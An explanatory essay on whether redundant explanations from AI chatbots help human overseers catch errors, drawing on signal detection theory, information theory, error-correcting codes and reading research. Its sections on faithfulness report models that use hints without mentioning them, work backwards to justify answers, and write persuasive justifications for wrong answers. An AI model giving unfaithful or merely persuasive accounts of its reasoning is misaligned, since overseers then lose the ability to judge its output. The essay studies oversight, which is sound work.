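# Does redundant explanation help people catch AI errors, or does it add noise?

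## What is redundant explanation, and how is its help measured?

AI systems that answer in ordinary language rarely give only the answer. They often restate the request, give reasons, list their steps, repeat the conclusion and add another argument for it. Much of this is redundant, meaning that a reader could predict or derive some or all of it from the rest of the message. The term is neutral here, because redundancy can be useful. Engineers add it to error-correcting codes, for example, so that a receiver can tell when noise has damaged a signal.

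Whether redundancy also helps people matters because many safeguards rely on an overseer, the person who must accept, reject or correct an AI system's output. An accurate system does not guarantee that the overseer will decide well. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They scored 55.5% without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they kept their own first answer in 72% of disagreements. Buijsman takes such results as a reason to want explanations, but concedes that current ones typically fall short of what overseers need. The argument depends on the empirical question of whether an explanation helps people tell good output from bad.

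### Five kinds of redundancy

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot when she will arrive in Paris if her train leaves London at 14:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes. The chatbot answers "17:15". There are five ways to add redundancy to that answer.

| Kind | What the chatbot adds | What the traveller gains |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word repetition | "You arrive at 17:15. 17:15." | The same words again |
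| Restatement | "That is a quarter past five in the afternoon." | The same claim in another form |
| Elaboration | "14:40 plus two hours is 16:40, and 35 minutes more is 17:15." | Smaller claims to check |
| Second derivation | "In minutes from midnight, 880 plus 155 is 1,035, which is 17:15." | Another route to the result |
| Outside evidence | A link to the railway's timetable | A record the chatbot did not write |

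Repetition and restatement add words but no evidence. If the chatbot had got the sum wrong, it would have repeated or reworded the wrong time just the same. Elaboration is a middle case. It adds no facts beyond those the traveller supplied, but it shows the inputs and splits one claim into several that are each easier to check. If the chatbot had wrongly used 14:30 as the departure time, she would see "14:30 plus two hours" and could check her ticket.

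A second derivation is an independent check, and adds evidence, only to the extent that it would not usually repeat the first one's mistake. Counting in minutes guards against a slip in carrying minutes over into hours, but not against a misread departure time. If the departure time is misread as 14:30, both derivations give an arrival time of 17:05, and their agreement looks like confirmation even though both contain the same mistake, called a shared error. The timetable comes from a different source, so it avoids the chatbot's mistakes, provided the link is genuine and the traveller opens it. Many people would not open it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people answers from a fictitious chatbot and attached clickable sources to four of the answers each person saw. 189 of the participants never opened a source.

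### Three faults to catch

The simplest fault is a wrong answer, such as 17:05 instead of 17:15. A misread request is harder to see. Paris is an hour ahead of London, so "17:15" may be correct in London time, but a traveller arranging to meet a friend at the station in Paris needs 18:15. The remaining fault is the overseer misreading a correct answer. If the chatbot writes "17:15 London time, 18:15 in Paris" and the traveller skims it and tells her friend to come at 17:15, the friend will wait an hour.

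Redundancy that helps with one of these can be useless for another. The count in minutes could expose 17:05 as wrong, but it repeats the confusion about clocks. The phrase "by London clocks" adds nothing to the sum, but it would expose the misreading at once, as would the timetable, which prints local times. Plain repetition can help when the traveller skims, because a second mention of 18:15 gives them another chance to notice it.

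### What an explanation can reveal about the model

Elaboration can also lead readers to infer that the steps on the page are the steps the model took, which may not be true. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after its answer is fixed, so it cannot have contributed to that answer. Kim and colleagues produced such explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct. They did this for both right and wrong answers, and ChatGPT wrote a supporting paragraph for each.

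A reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, contributes to the answer, but that does not make it a description of how the model reached it. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces readers and presents a valid path to the answer, from a faithful one, which accurately reflects the causal process that produced it. They compare the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person would write down intermediate results, leave out most of the mental work and perhaps use private abbreviations. The board would hold what the person needed to continue, and an outsider could easily misinterpret it.

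Their worked example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. A program that computes each number from the earlier ones prints 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, but nobody could recover the formula with certainty from that list. A variant that adds 10 to every number it stores and subtracts 10 when it reads one back works equally well, but its list would mislead anyone who took the numbers literally.

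Anthropic found something similar when it traced the internal computation of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one approximating the sum and another determining its last digit. When asked how it reached 95, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is valid and gives the right total but isn't the method it used. Anthropic also found a faithful case, in which internal features matched the written steps for the square root of 0.64, and an unfaithful one, in which the model took a hint about the answer to a harder problem and worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. The technique captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so these examples don't show how often the model's explanations are faithful.

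The usual large-scale test also uses hints. Researchers add a suggested answer to the prompt and look for cases where the model changes its answer but never mentions the hint in its reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) gives this pattern as its example of unfaithful reasoning. The measured frequency depends heavily on the scorer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic classifier rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6%. The same paper found that the models' thinking text showed an awareness of hints that was missing from their visible answers, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) points out that such filtering would matter to anyone monitoring a model. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and notes that a model may mention a hint in a closing check that had no influence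 on its reasoning.

An overseer who finds a false step has found a flaw in the argument, whether or not the model relied on that step. If she finds none, she has learned that a sound argument for the answer exists. That is enough for a train time but not for a ranking of job applicants, because several rankings may have reasonable arguments behind them, and the explanation may not mention what led the model to choose this one, such as an applicant's surname. A longer explanation from the same model may leave it out too.

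### Detection, false alarms and d'

Measuring whether an explanation helped people requires at least the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that people reject, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Measuring only how often people agree with the AI system is not enough, because they may agree more with everything, including its errors.

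Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s and the study of faint signals in noise, turns those two rates into two more informative quantities. Sensitivity, written d', is how well a person tells right outputs from wrong ones. Response bias is a general leaning to accept or to reject, whatever the output's correctness. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed the theory as a framework for human oversight. In the standard model, as Landy sets it out in *Signal Detection Theory*, the observer boils all the evidence down to a single number that varies from case to case. For an overseer, that number would be how sound an output seems. Right outputs score higher on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the overseer draws a line somewhere and accepts whatever falls above it. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves' peaks,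 in standard deviations. Bias is where she draws the line. In terms of acceptance:

d' = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d' of zero means the overseer cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of bias is c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)], and a positive c means the overseer tends to accept.

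Take an invented overseer who judges 100 right and 100 wrong answers, first without explanations and then with explanations of two different sorts.

| | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 40 | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Persuasive explanation | 85 | 60 | 40% | 15% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Revealing explanation | 80 | 30 | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |

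Without explanations, d' is z(0.70) − z(0.40), or 0.524 + 0.253, which is 0.78. With the persuasive explanation, it is z(0.85) − z(0.60), or 1.036 − 0.253, which is also 0.78. The overseer now accepts 145 answers instead of 110, so her trust has risen, but she distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than before. With the revealing explanation, she still accepts 110 answers, but not the same ones. A study that recorded only overall agreement would report a large effect for the persuasive explanation and none for the revealing one.

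Accuracy misleads in a different way, because it depends on how often the system is right. On the even mixture above, the persuasive explanation lowers the overseer's correct decisions from 130 to 125 out of 200. If she instead judges 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, with the same acceptance rates, the explanation raises her correct decisions from 690 to 805 out of 1,000, even though she accepts 60 errors instead of 40. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations of AI assistance because scores for performance and reliance do not reveal a shift in the evidence people require. Such a shift is not always a mistake. Landy shows that an ideal observer demands stronger evidence when a signal is rare and weaker evidence when missing one would be disastrous, and airport baggage screeners face both conditions.

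Applied to the percentages that Kim and colleagues published, the formula separates how readily people accept answers from how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, which agreement alone does not. When the chatbot gave a bare answer, people accepted 67.2% of right answers and 78.2% of wrong ones, a d' of about −0.33. They accepted wrong answers more often because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of their pilot participants answered correctly. Explanations raised the two rates to 78.2% and 82.8%, for a d' of about −0.17. Sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 68.2%, for a d' of about 0.15. These are rough values from pooled data, and the change in d' with explanations is too small to rely on. Still, explanations mostly made people more accepting, whereas sources helped them tell right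 answers from wrong ones.

Labels vary between papers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use "false alarm" in *Beyond AI advice* for following wrong advice, which is called overreliance here. They reanalysed 16 conditions with explained advice, covering more than 50,000 human decisions, and found no clear overall pattern in either sensitivity or bias. The explanations in those conditions included highlighted words, heatmaps and example cases, which are quite different from a chatbot's paragraphs.

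Added explanation can also bias overseers towards rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used five language models, not people, to oversee restaurant recommendations, and attached increasingly detailed accounts of the checks supposedly behind each one. Detection stayed close to 100%, but the false alarm rate in the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96%. The models could always see a review that exposed the error, so the result does not extend to concealed errors.

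None of these measures detect when an overseer misunderstands a correct answer but accepts it, because they count that as a success. They also miss a misread request whenever the answer key is based on the same misreading.

### The two rival claims

The case for redundancy is that it gives readers more to check. With only an answer, they must either trust it or redo the whole task. Each added part could conflict with another part, with the request or with something the reader knows. Such conflicts are more likely when the answer is wrong, because its errors have to be consistent to avoid them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Readers could catch the error by dividing one figure by the other, which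 they could not have done with "yes" alone. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in that experiment contradicted themselves, compared with none of the 12 for right answers. On this view, redundancy reduces the verification cost, the time and effort a person needs to check an output, and d' should rise.

The opposing claim is that the clue may be there, but readers are unlikely to find it. Each extra sentence competes for attention with the one that matters, and a person who would have checked one figure carefully may check five carelessly, which lowers d'. People favour longer and more detailed explanations, and developers often tune models on human preferences, so tuning may add detail that pleases readers rather than detail that exposes mistakes. Chen and colleagues call an agent's account of its own checking "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence". Explanations may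 also discourage further questions. When Kim and colleagues added an explanation to a wrong answer, the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question dropped from 65.3% to 27.6%. If explanations mainly persuade, d' stays the same and c moves towards acceptance.

Both claims can be true of the same sentence. "14:30 plus two hours" helps a traveller catch the mistake if she is holding her ticket, but only reassures her if the ticket is in her bag.

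## When can redundancy reveal an error in principle?

A traveller who compares her ticket with the chatbot's "14:30 plus two hours" catches the mistake because the two cannot both be right. Extra text exposes errors in the same way, because a reader who sees a combination of words or digits that no correct message could contain knows that something is wrong. Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable equipment, makes this idea exact. It also identifies errors that no amount of extra text from the same source will expose.

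### How redundant is English?

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by entropy, H, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions a well-informed guesser needs, on average, to identify the next symbol. If the possible symbols have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. Entropy reaches its maximum, Hmax, when all the symbols are equally likely. Shannon defined redundancy as the fraction by which a source falls short of that maximum:

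redundancy = 1 − H/Hmax

Times on a 24-hour clock are a small example. Four digits can form 10,000 strings, so Hmax is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Only 1,440 of those strings are valid times. If all of them are equally likely, H is log₂ 1,440, or 10.5 bits, and the redundancy is about 21%.

English, with 26 letters and a space, has an Hmax of about 4.75 bits per character. Shannon first estimated its redundancy at roughly 50%, counting only patterns up to about eight letters long. One of his methods was to delete letters from a passage and see whether a reader could restore them. Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, he took longer patterns into account by having a person guess text letter by letter. The first guess was right 36 times in 100 when the person knew the previous two letters, and 80 times in 100 when they knew the previous 100. From such counts he calculated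 that a letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits once the reader knows the previous 100, which implies a redundancy of between 73% and 87%. He gave round figures of one bit and 75%.

Researchers now play the same guessing game with language models. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran a model over 925 Reddit stories and found a result consistent with one bit per character. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four models on web text and found values within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context. The text kept getting slightly more predictable as the context grew to about 10,000 characters.

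These figures describe how well a reader can predict letters, which depends on spelling, grammar and topic. A reader can restore the missing letter in "Par_s", but that doesn't help them check what time a train arrives there.

### Why a fully compressed message hides its errors

Suppose a station has four platforms and sends the platform number as two binary digits (00, 01, 10 or 11). No shorter code would work, so the redundancy is zero. If noise flips one digit of 01, the result is 00 or 11. Both are valid platform numbers, so the receiver can't tell from the message that anything went wrong. Shannon made the same point about language, noting that with zero redundancy any sequence of letters would be a reasonable text and any grid of letters would be a crossword.

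Clock times are a little better at revealing errors. Of the 36 ways to change one digit of 17:15, 12 produce an impossible time, such as 27:15 or 17:75, which a reader could reject on sight. The other 24 produce a valid time, such as 17:05. The format's small redundancy therefore lets a reader catch only a third of single-digit errors in this example.

A chatbot's bare "yes" resembles the platform number. The only alternative, "no", is just as well formed, so nothing in the reply itself could show that it is wrong. Uncompressed English telegraph messages, by contrast, were redundant enough that the recipient could reconstruct a sizable fraction of garbled letters from the context. Shannon estimated that compressing the English could save about half the transmission time, but this would remove the redundancy that made such corrections possible.

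### Parity, repetition and distance

Engineers add redundancy to messages rather than relying on whatever is already there. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, described two computers whose 8,900 relays had a total of two or three failures a day. The machines checked themselves, so the failures did not produce undetected errors, but detection was enough only when somebody was there to deal with the problem. On nights and weekends the machines ran unattended, and a detected failure often halted a calculation.

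The simplest check is a parity bit, an extra binary digit that makes the number of 1s even. The message 1011 has three 1s, so the sender adds another and transmits 10111. If noise flips any one digit, the count becomes odd and the receiver knows that the message is damaged, though not where. If noise flips two digits, the count is still even and the receiver doesn't detect the error.

If each digit has a 10% chance of flipping, about 41% of five-digit blocks arrive with errors, and the parity check detects 82% of those. In 6.6% of all blocks, only the parity bit flips, so the check flags an error even though the message is correct. Similarly, an explanation can cause a false alarm when the answer is right but a supporting detail is wrong.

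A sender can also transmit every digit three times. In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, MacKay works through this repetition code at the same 10% flip rate. The receiver can either take a majority vote among the three copies or reject any group whose copies differ and ask for it again.

| What noise does to the three copies | How often | Majority vote | Rejecting any mismatch |
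|---|---|---|---|
| Flips none | 72.9% | Right | Accepts the right digit |
| Flips one | 24.3% | Right | Rejects |
| Flips two | 2.7% | Wrong | Rejects |
| Flips all three | 0.1% | Wrong | Accepts the wrong digit |

The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single copy. The receiver who rejects mismatches accepts a wrong digit only 0.1% of the time, but has to ask again in 27% of cases. MacKay calculates that it would take about 60 copies to reach the error rate a disk drive needs, which is one in a quadrillion.

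Hamming used a measure of distance to explain what such codes have in common. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, so 000 and 111 are three apart. If every pair of valid messages is at least two apart, a single flip cannot turn one into another, and the receiver can detect it. If they are at least three apart, a message with one flip is nearer to the original than to any other valid message, so the receiver can correct it too. Detection takes less redundancy than correction. According to Error Correction Zoo's *Repetition code*, a receiver with n copies of a digit can detect up to n − 1 flips but correct only up to (n − 1)/2.

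Overlapping checks need fewer digits than copies to correct an error. Hamming's seven-digit code carries four digits of information and three parity bits, each covering a different group of positions (1-3-5-7, 2-3-6-7 and 4-5-6-7). In his example, the sender transmits 0111100 and noise changes the fifth digit, giving 0111000. The checks on 1-3-5-7 and 4-5-6-7 fail, while the check on 2-3-6-7 passes. Only position 5 is in both failing groups but not the passing one, so the receiver knows which digit to change back. Repeating each information digit three times would take 12 digits to guarantee the same correction.

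Elaboration can locate a mistake in much the same way. If a chatbot gives a departure of 14:40, a journey of 2 hours 35 minutes and an arrival of 17:05, the traveller can tell that the figures don't fit but not which one is wrong. If it also writes "16:40 after two hours", she can see that the first step is right and the last one is wrong. Often she doesn't need the extra step because, unlike Hamming's computers when they ran unattended at the weekend, she can check the timetable once she notices the mismatch.

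### Language as an error-correcting code

English resists noise, although nobody designed it to. Yngve (1954), in *Mechanical Translation*, discussed early machine translation experiments in which each word of a foreign text was replaced with a list of all its possible English equivalents. The lists allowed millions or billions of different sentences, yet a reader could usually pick out the intended one. Yngve's explanation was that language works like an error-correcting code, because only a few of the possible sequences are permissible.

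He showed this for words with a calculation based on Shannon's figures. A vocabulary of 8,727 equally likely words would have an entropy of 13.08 bits per word, and accounting for how often each word is used lowers that only to 11.82. Random strings of the same average length, 4.5 letters, would have about 21 bits. So most of the redundancy exists because most letter strings are not words, and little of it comes from some words being more common than others.

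Language also has constraints on several levels at once, which the codes of Yngve's day did not. Few letter sequences are words, few word sequences are phrases, few phrase sequences are sentences, and few sentence sequences make coherent paragraphs. A reader can detect the error in "You arive in Paris" from the misspelled word alone, but needs the phrase to detect the one in "You arrive in Pairs". In "You arrive at 17:15, in good time for lunch", every word and phrase is acceptable, so the reader has to consider the whole sentence to notice the error. Yngve noted that a reader sometimes cannot determine what a word must have been until several sentences later. He added that nobody had thoroughly investigated how efficient these constraints are.

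Psychologists have since turned the analogy into a theory of how people understand sentences. In the noisy-channel account, which *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* traces to Shannon, Levy, and Gibson and colleagues, the reader assumes that the words she perceives may be a corrupted version of what the writer meant. She weighs the possibilities by Bayes' rule:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(perceived | intended) × P(intended)

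A reading is likely if someone could plausibly mean it and a small slip would turn it into the words on the page. Several experiments, including one by Gibson and colleagues, found that people often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes the finding as firmly established and its cause as disputed. Some researchers think that readers make the error when working out the sentence's meaning from its form, while others think that readers understand the sentence correctly but make the error when answering the question about it.

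Grammar provides similar cases. In "The gift for the children are under the bed", the subject and verb don't agree. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* lists four grammatical sentences the writer could have meant, which differ in whether there is one gift or more and one child or more. On this account, readers infer the intended sentence from what they expect the message to be and how often people make each kind of error.

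The theory also describes how a reader might notice that something is wrong. In Levy's version, as *Does Local Coherence Lead to Targeted Regressions and Illusions of Grammaticality?* explains it, new words produce an error signal when they change the reader's belief about earlier words, and a larger change produces a stronger signal.

This skill at repair has a drawback for an overseer. Suppose a chatbot summarises a lease and writes "The landlord pays the tenant £900 a month". A reader might think that one lease in 1,000 has such a term, and that the chatbot swaps two nouns in one sentence out of 100. By Bayes' rule, a slip is then about ten times as likely as the literal meaning, so she reads the sentence as if the tenant pays. That is the right response if the chatbot only made a slip of wording. But if it has confused the two parties throughout its analysis, she has corrected the clue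 that would have revealed the confusion. Her repair hides the error even if she reads every word, so this problem is separate from readers' failure to notice contradictions at all.

### Errors made before the encoding

In all of these codes, the damage happens after the message has been encoded. In MacKay's diagram of a communication system, a source produces a message, an encoder adds redundancy, a noisy channel corrupts the result, and a decoder uses the redundancy to work out both the original message and the noise. The system succeeds if the decoder recovers what the source produced, whether or not it was true. Shannon called the meaning of messages irrelevant to the engineering problem, and Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, pointed out that a message full of meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information.

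An AI system's mistake usually happens at the source, as when the chatbot misreads the departure time as 14:30 and every later step and restatement agrees on 17:05. The equivalent in the repetition code is a source that produces 0 when the truth is 1. The encoder sends 000, all three copies arrive intact, and the vote is unanimous for the wrong digit. More copies or a greater Hamming distance would not help, because the receiver has a valid encoding of a wrong message.

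This can be put as a formal limit. If the request and the answer completely determine the explanation, then

H(correctness | request, answer, explanation) = H(correctness | request, answer)

If a reader already has the request and the answer, reading the explanation does not change how uncertain she is about whether the answer is right. Shannon proved a related result about devices that convert one sequence of symbols into another by fixed rules. The output's entropy is never greater than the input's, so the conversion can make a message longer but cannot add information.

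The limit only partly applies to real explanations, because the answer does not completely determine them. When a model justifies a wrong answer, it also draws on other things it has learned, some of which may be correct. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, for example, the population figures revealed that the answer about Brazil was wrong. A model may also make a writing error, such as working out 17:15 but typing 17:51 in one of three places. This is noise after the encoding, and the other two mentions expose it.

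Information can also be lost as someone reads, so repetition helps a traveller who skims for the same reason that it protects a telegram from noise. Shannon wrote that redundancy must suit the structure of the noise it is meant to combat.

The formal limit also assumes a reader with unlimited time and skill, who could work out every consequence of the request and the answer. Such a reader wouldn't need the chatbot's intermediate sums, but they make the answer easier for an actual traveller to check.

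### What agreement between two derivations is worth

A second derivation can add evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that a second derivation agrees with a right answer 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right, and the second derivation agrees with 720 of them. The strength of the evidence then depends on how often it also agrees with the 200 wrong answers.

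If the second derivation agrees with 10% of the wrong answers, 20 of the 740 answers with agreement are wrong, or about 2.7%. If it agrees with 90% of them, 180 of 900 are wrong, or 20%, and the overseer is as unsure as she was before she read the second derivation. The table adds a middle case and shows the sensitivity (d') of an overseer who accepts an answer if the derivations agree and rejects it if they don't.

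| Agreement with wrong answers | Chance of error if they agree | Chance of error if they disagree | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 69% | 2.56 |
| 50% | 12.2% | 56% | 1.28 |
| 90% | 20% | 20% | 0 |

In odds, the answer starts at 4 to 1 in favour of being right. Agreement from a derivation multiplies those odds by its rate of agreement with right answers divided by its rate of agreement with wrong ones. With rates of 90% and 10%, the factor is 9 and the odds become 36 to 1. With rates of 90% and 90%, the factor is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't by itself make a derivation a useful check, because one that agreed with every answer would also have a factor of 1. The ChatGPT explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment came close to agreeing with everything, since they supported right and wrong answers alike.

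Agreement between two derivations is also stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong derivations must agree. An arrival time can be wrong in hundreds of ways, so two unrelated errors will seldom produce the same wrong time. If the second derivation agreed with only 1% of wrong answers, its agreement would cut the chance of error to about 0.3%.

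MacKay's analysis of the repetition code has the same form. At a 10% flip rate, each received copy multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of the digit it shows. The factors multiply because the noise affects each copy independently. But derivations from a single model may share errors, and how often different models make the same mistakes has to be measured.

Even a modest share of common errors limits how well agreement indicates that an answer is right. Suppose that a quarter of the wrong answers, or 50 in every 1,000 answers, come from a misreading of the request, and every derivation repeats that misreading. The derivations then agree with those wrong answers 90% of the time, as often as they agree with right ones. Each derivation agrees with the other wrong answers 10% of the time, independently of the other derivations.

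| Further derivations, all agreeing | Chance of error, no shared errors | Chance of error, a quarter shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| Two | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| Three | 0.03% | 5.9% |

If the derivations share no errors, each additional one that agrees makes a wrong answer roughly nine times less likely. If they do share errors, the chance of a wrong answer can't fall below 5.9% (50 in 850), however many derivations agree. One additional derivation removes most of the errors that this method can remove, and after that the overseer would learn more from looking at her ticket. If she assumed the errors were independent, then after three derivations agreed she would think about one such answer in 3,000 was wrong, when the true figure was one in 17.

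### Proofs that a few spot checks can test

Redundancy has a much better record in theoretical computer science. A probabilistically checkable proof is a proof rewritten so that a checker can test it by reading a few randomly chosen digits. In 1992, Arora, Safra and others proved that any claim with an ordinary proof that a computer could verify in a reasonable time also has a proof of this kind. The rewritten proof is longer, but not impossibly so, and the checker needs only a small, fixed number of digits, however long the proof is. She always accepts a correct proof of a true claim, and she rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time. Ten rounds of checking reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in 1,000.

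In a simplified case, suppose someone claims that there is a string of binary digits that satisfies 1,000 parity conditions, each requiring a certain group of the digits to contain an even, or an odd, number of 1s. The ordinary proof is the string itself. If the claim is false, the string they offer may still satisfy 999 of the conditions, so a checker who tests ten at random will miss the failure 99% of the time.

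The rewritten proof is a table that gives the parity, even or odd, of every possible group of digits in the string. The checker tosses a coin for each condition and adds together the conditions whose coins come up heads. The sum is a single parity condition on some group of digits, so she can test it by reading one entry in the table. If at least one of the 1,000 conditions fails, the sum fails half the time, because once all the other coins have landed, a failing condition's coin decides whether the sum passes or fails. The chance that ten such tests all miss the failure is 1 in 1,024.

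A cheat might fill the table with entries that don't come from any string. To guard against that, the checker also picks two groups of digits at random and reads three entries: one for each group, and one for the digits that belong to exactly one of them. In a genuine table, the third parity is odd exactly when the first two differ. A table that nearly always passes this test must be nearly identical to the table for some string.

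The method works because the table spreads out every error, so the tables for any two different strings differ in half their entries. For example, changing one digit of the string changes the parity of every group that contains it, which is half the table. However, the table doubles in size with each added digit, and a 20-digit string needs more than a million entries. The full theorem uses subtler codes to keep the proof to a manageable length, and it covers much more than parity conditions.

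The table adds no information to the string, but it vastly reduces the work of checking. That makes these proofs the best formal argument that redundancy can help an overseer with little time. However, the argument depends on conditions that a chatbot's explanation does not meet.

An error in prose usually affects only a small part of the text. If one sentence in a 40-sentence explanation is wrong, a reader who checks five sentences at random will find it one time in eight. If the chatbot pads the explanation to 80 sentences, her chance falls to one in 16. The format of a probabilistically checkable proof forces any attempt to support a false claim to contain errors in many places. Ordinary prose has no such constraint, so a model can change one figure in an explanation and leave every other sentence as it was.

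The checker also needs a precise claim and a mechanical test that each part either passes or fails. "The train arrives at 17:15" could be put in that form, but for "This applicant has the most relevant experience", someone would first have to decide what counts as relevant and how to weigh it. The checker must also choose at random which parts to check, after the proof is fixed, whereas a person reading a chatbot's answer may well look at the conclusion and the first few lines. Computer programs and proofs written for proof-checking software come closer to meeting these conditions than ordinary explanations do.

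Even a perfect proof of this kind would start from the premises it was given, so it would not expose a misread departure time.

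## Do people notice when parts of an explanation disagree?

Hamming's computers checked themselves automatically and detected failed relays. A person reading a chatbot's explanation doesn't automatically check it this way. She may read that Brazil has 213 million people and that South America has 430 million without dividing one figure by the other. Overlap between two parts of a text can expose an error only if the reader remembers both and compares them. Psychologists studied how often readers do this long before chatbots existed, and two recent experiments tested it on answers written by language models.

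### Readers who went looking for contradictions

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 psychology students short texts and told them to search for contradictions. An experimenter first went through a practice text with them, pointing out and explaining two contradictions. The students then worked at their own pace with the whole text in front of them. A detection counted only if they wrote down the numbers of the two conflicting sentences and said what the conflict was.

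The conflicting sentences were next to each other at the end of the text. In a passage on the Black Death, for example, the plague had left landlords with far fewer serfs according to one sentence, but according to the next, the serfs became free because their number had increased.

Half the students read only the final paragraph, and the other half read it after two introductory paragraphs. The researchers also varied the grammar of the last sentence. In one text, it followed a sentence about voters' fluctuating preferences. One version explained "this stability in the opinions of the electorate", which presents the stability as already mentioned. The other ended "thus stabilizing political opinions", which presents it as a new conclusion. Each student read one text with each kind of last sentence and one text without a contradiction.

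| Students who found the contradiction | Phrased as already mentioned | Phrased as new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 42 of 47 (89%) | 32 of 47 (68%) |
| Three paragraphs | 30 of 47 (64%) | 18 of 47 (38%) |

Adding introductory paragraphs lowered detection from 79% to 51% overall, although the last two sentences, which contained the contradiction, were unchanged. The additions did not make students more reluctant to report a problem. In texts without a contradiction, 15% of the one-paragraph readers and 19% of the three-paragraph readers wrongly reported one in the last two sentences. From these figures, d' falls from roughly 1.8 to 0.9. The lapses were spread across students about as evenly as chance would predict, so a few careless students don't account for them.

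The illusion in the title is feeling sure you have understood a text when you have missed a contradiction in it. Of the 29 students who missed the contradiction in the hardest condition, 24 rated their understanding at 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. In two earlier pilot studies, people read a 1,600-word text on visual perception without being told to look for contradictions. More than 90% were confident they had understood a late passage that contradicted what came before. The researchers interviewed readers in the second pilot afterwards, and none said they had noticed the contradiction but not mentioned it.

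### Why readers miss contradictions

Glenberg and colleagues proposed that readers try to connect each new sentence to something they have already read. When they read "this stability," they look back for the stability and find fluctuation instead. "Thus stabilizing" does not refer back to anything, so they add the claim to what they know without checking it. With more paragraphs, readers have more ideas to connect a sentence to and are less likely to choose the one it contradicts. The proposal also explains why they stay confident, since readers assume they understand a text until they notice a problem.

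Chatbots often introduce a conclusion with "thus" or "therefore", and students in this experiment were worse at checking text with similar phrasing. But the students expected a true-or-false test on each text, which may have encouraged them to read sentence by sentence. The researchers thought introductory paragraphs might help readers preparing for an essay, because those readers would be building an overall picture of the subject.

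A reader can miss a contradiction because she never had both statements in memory, or because she had both but never compared them. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* examines these two causes in primary school pupils, and studies of older readers have found evidence of both.

In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) had people read short paragraphs containing contradictory statements. Many did not notice the contradictions. When later asked what they had read, these readers often recalled only one of the two statements or neither, or they explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch reproduced this pattern in a computer model of reading in which ideas that fit the overall interpretation grow stronger and ideas that don't fit fade. To simulate the readers who missed contradictions, they exaggerated the weight given to important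 statements. On this account, these people read in the normal way but believe too strongly in their first interpretation of the text or in what they thought beforehand.

Other readers seem to have the facts they need and still not use them. Psychologists call a reader's continuous check on whether a text is accurate and consistent "validation" (Richter and Singer, 2017). One sign of it is that people read a sentence more slowly when it conflicts with an earlier one. Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, found this slowing, then asked people to judge whether the same kind of sentence was consistent with the text. Participants overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. But when the researchers turned the sentences into explicit questions, people did about as well on the inconsistent ones as on the consistent ones. The researchers concluded that readers had taken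 in the relevant facts, and that they may never become aware of the check that slows their reading.

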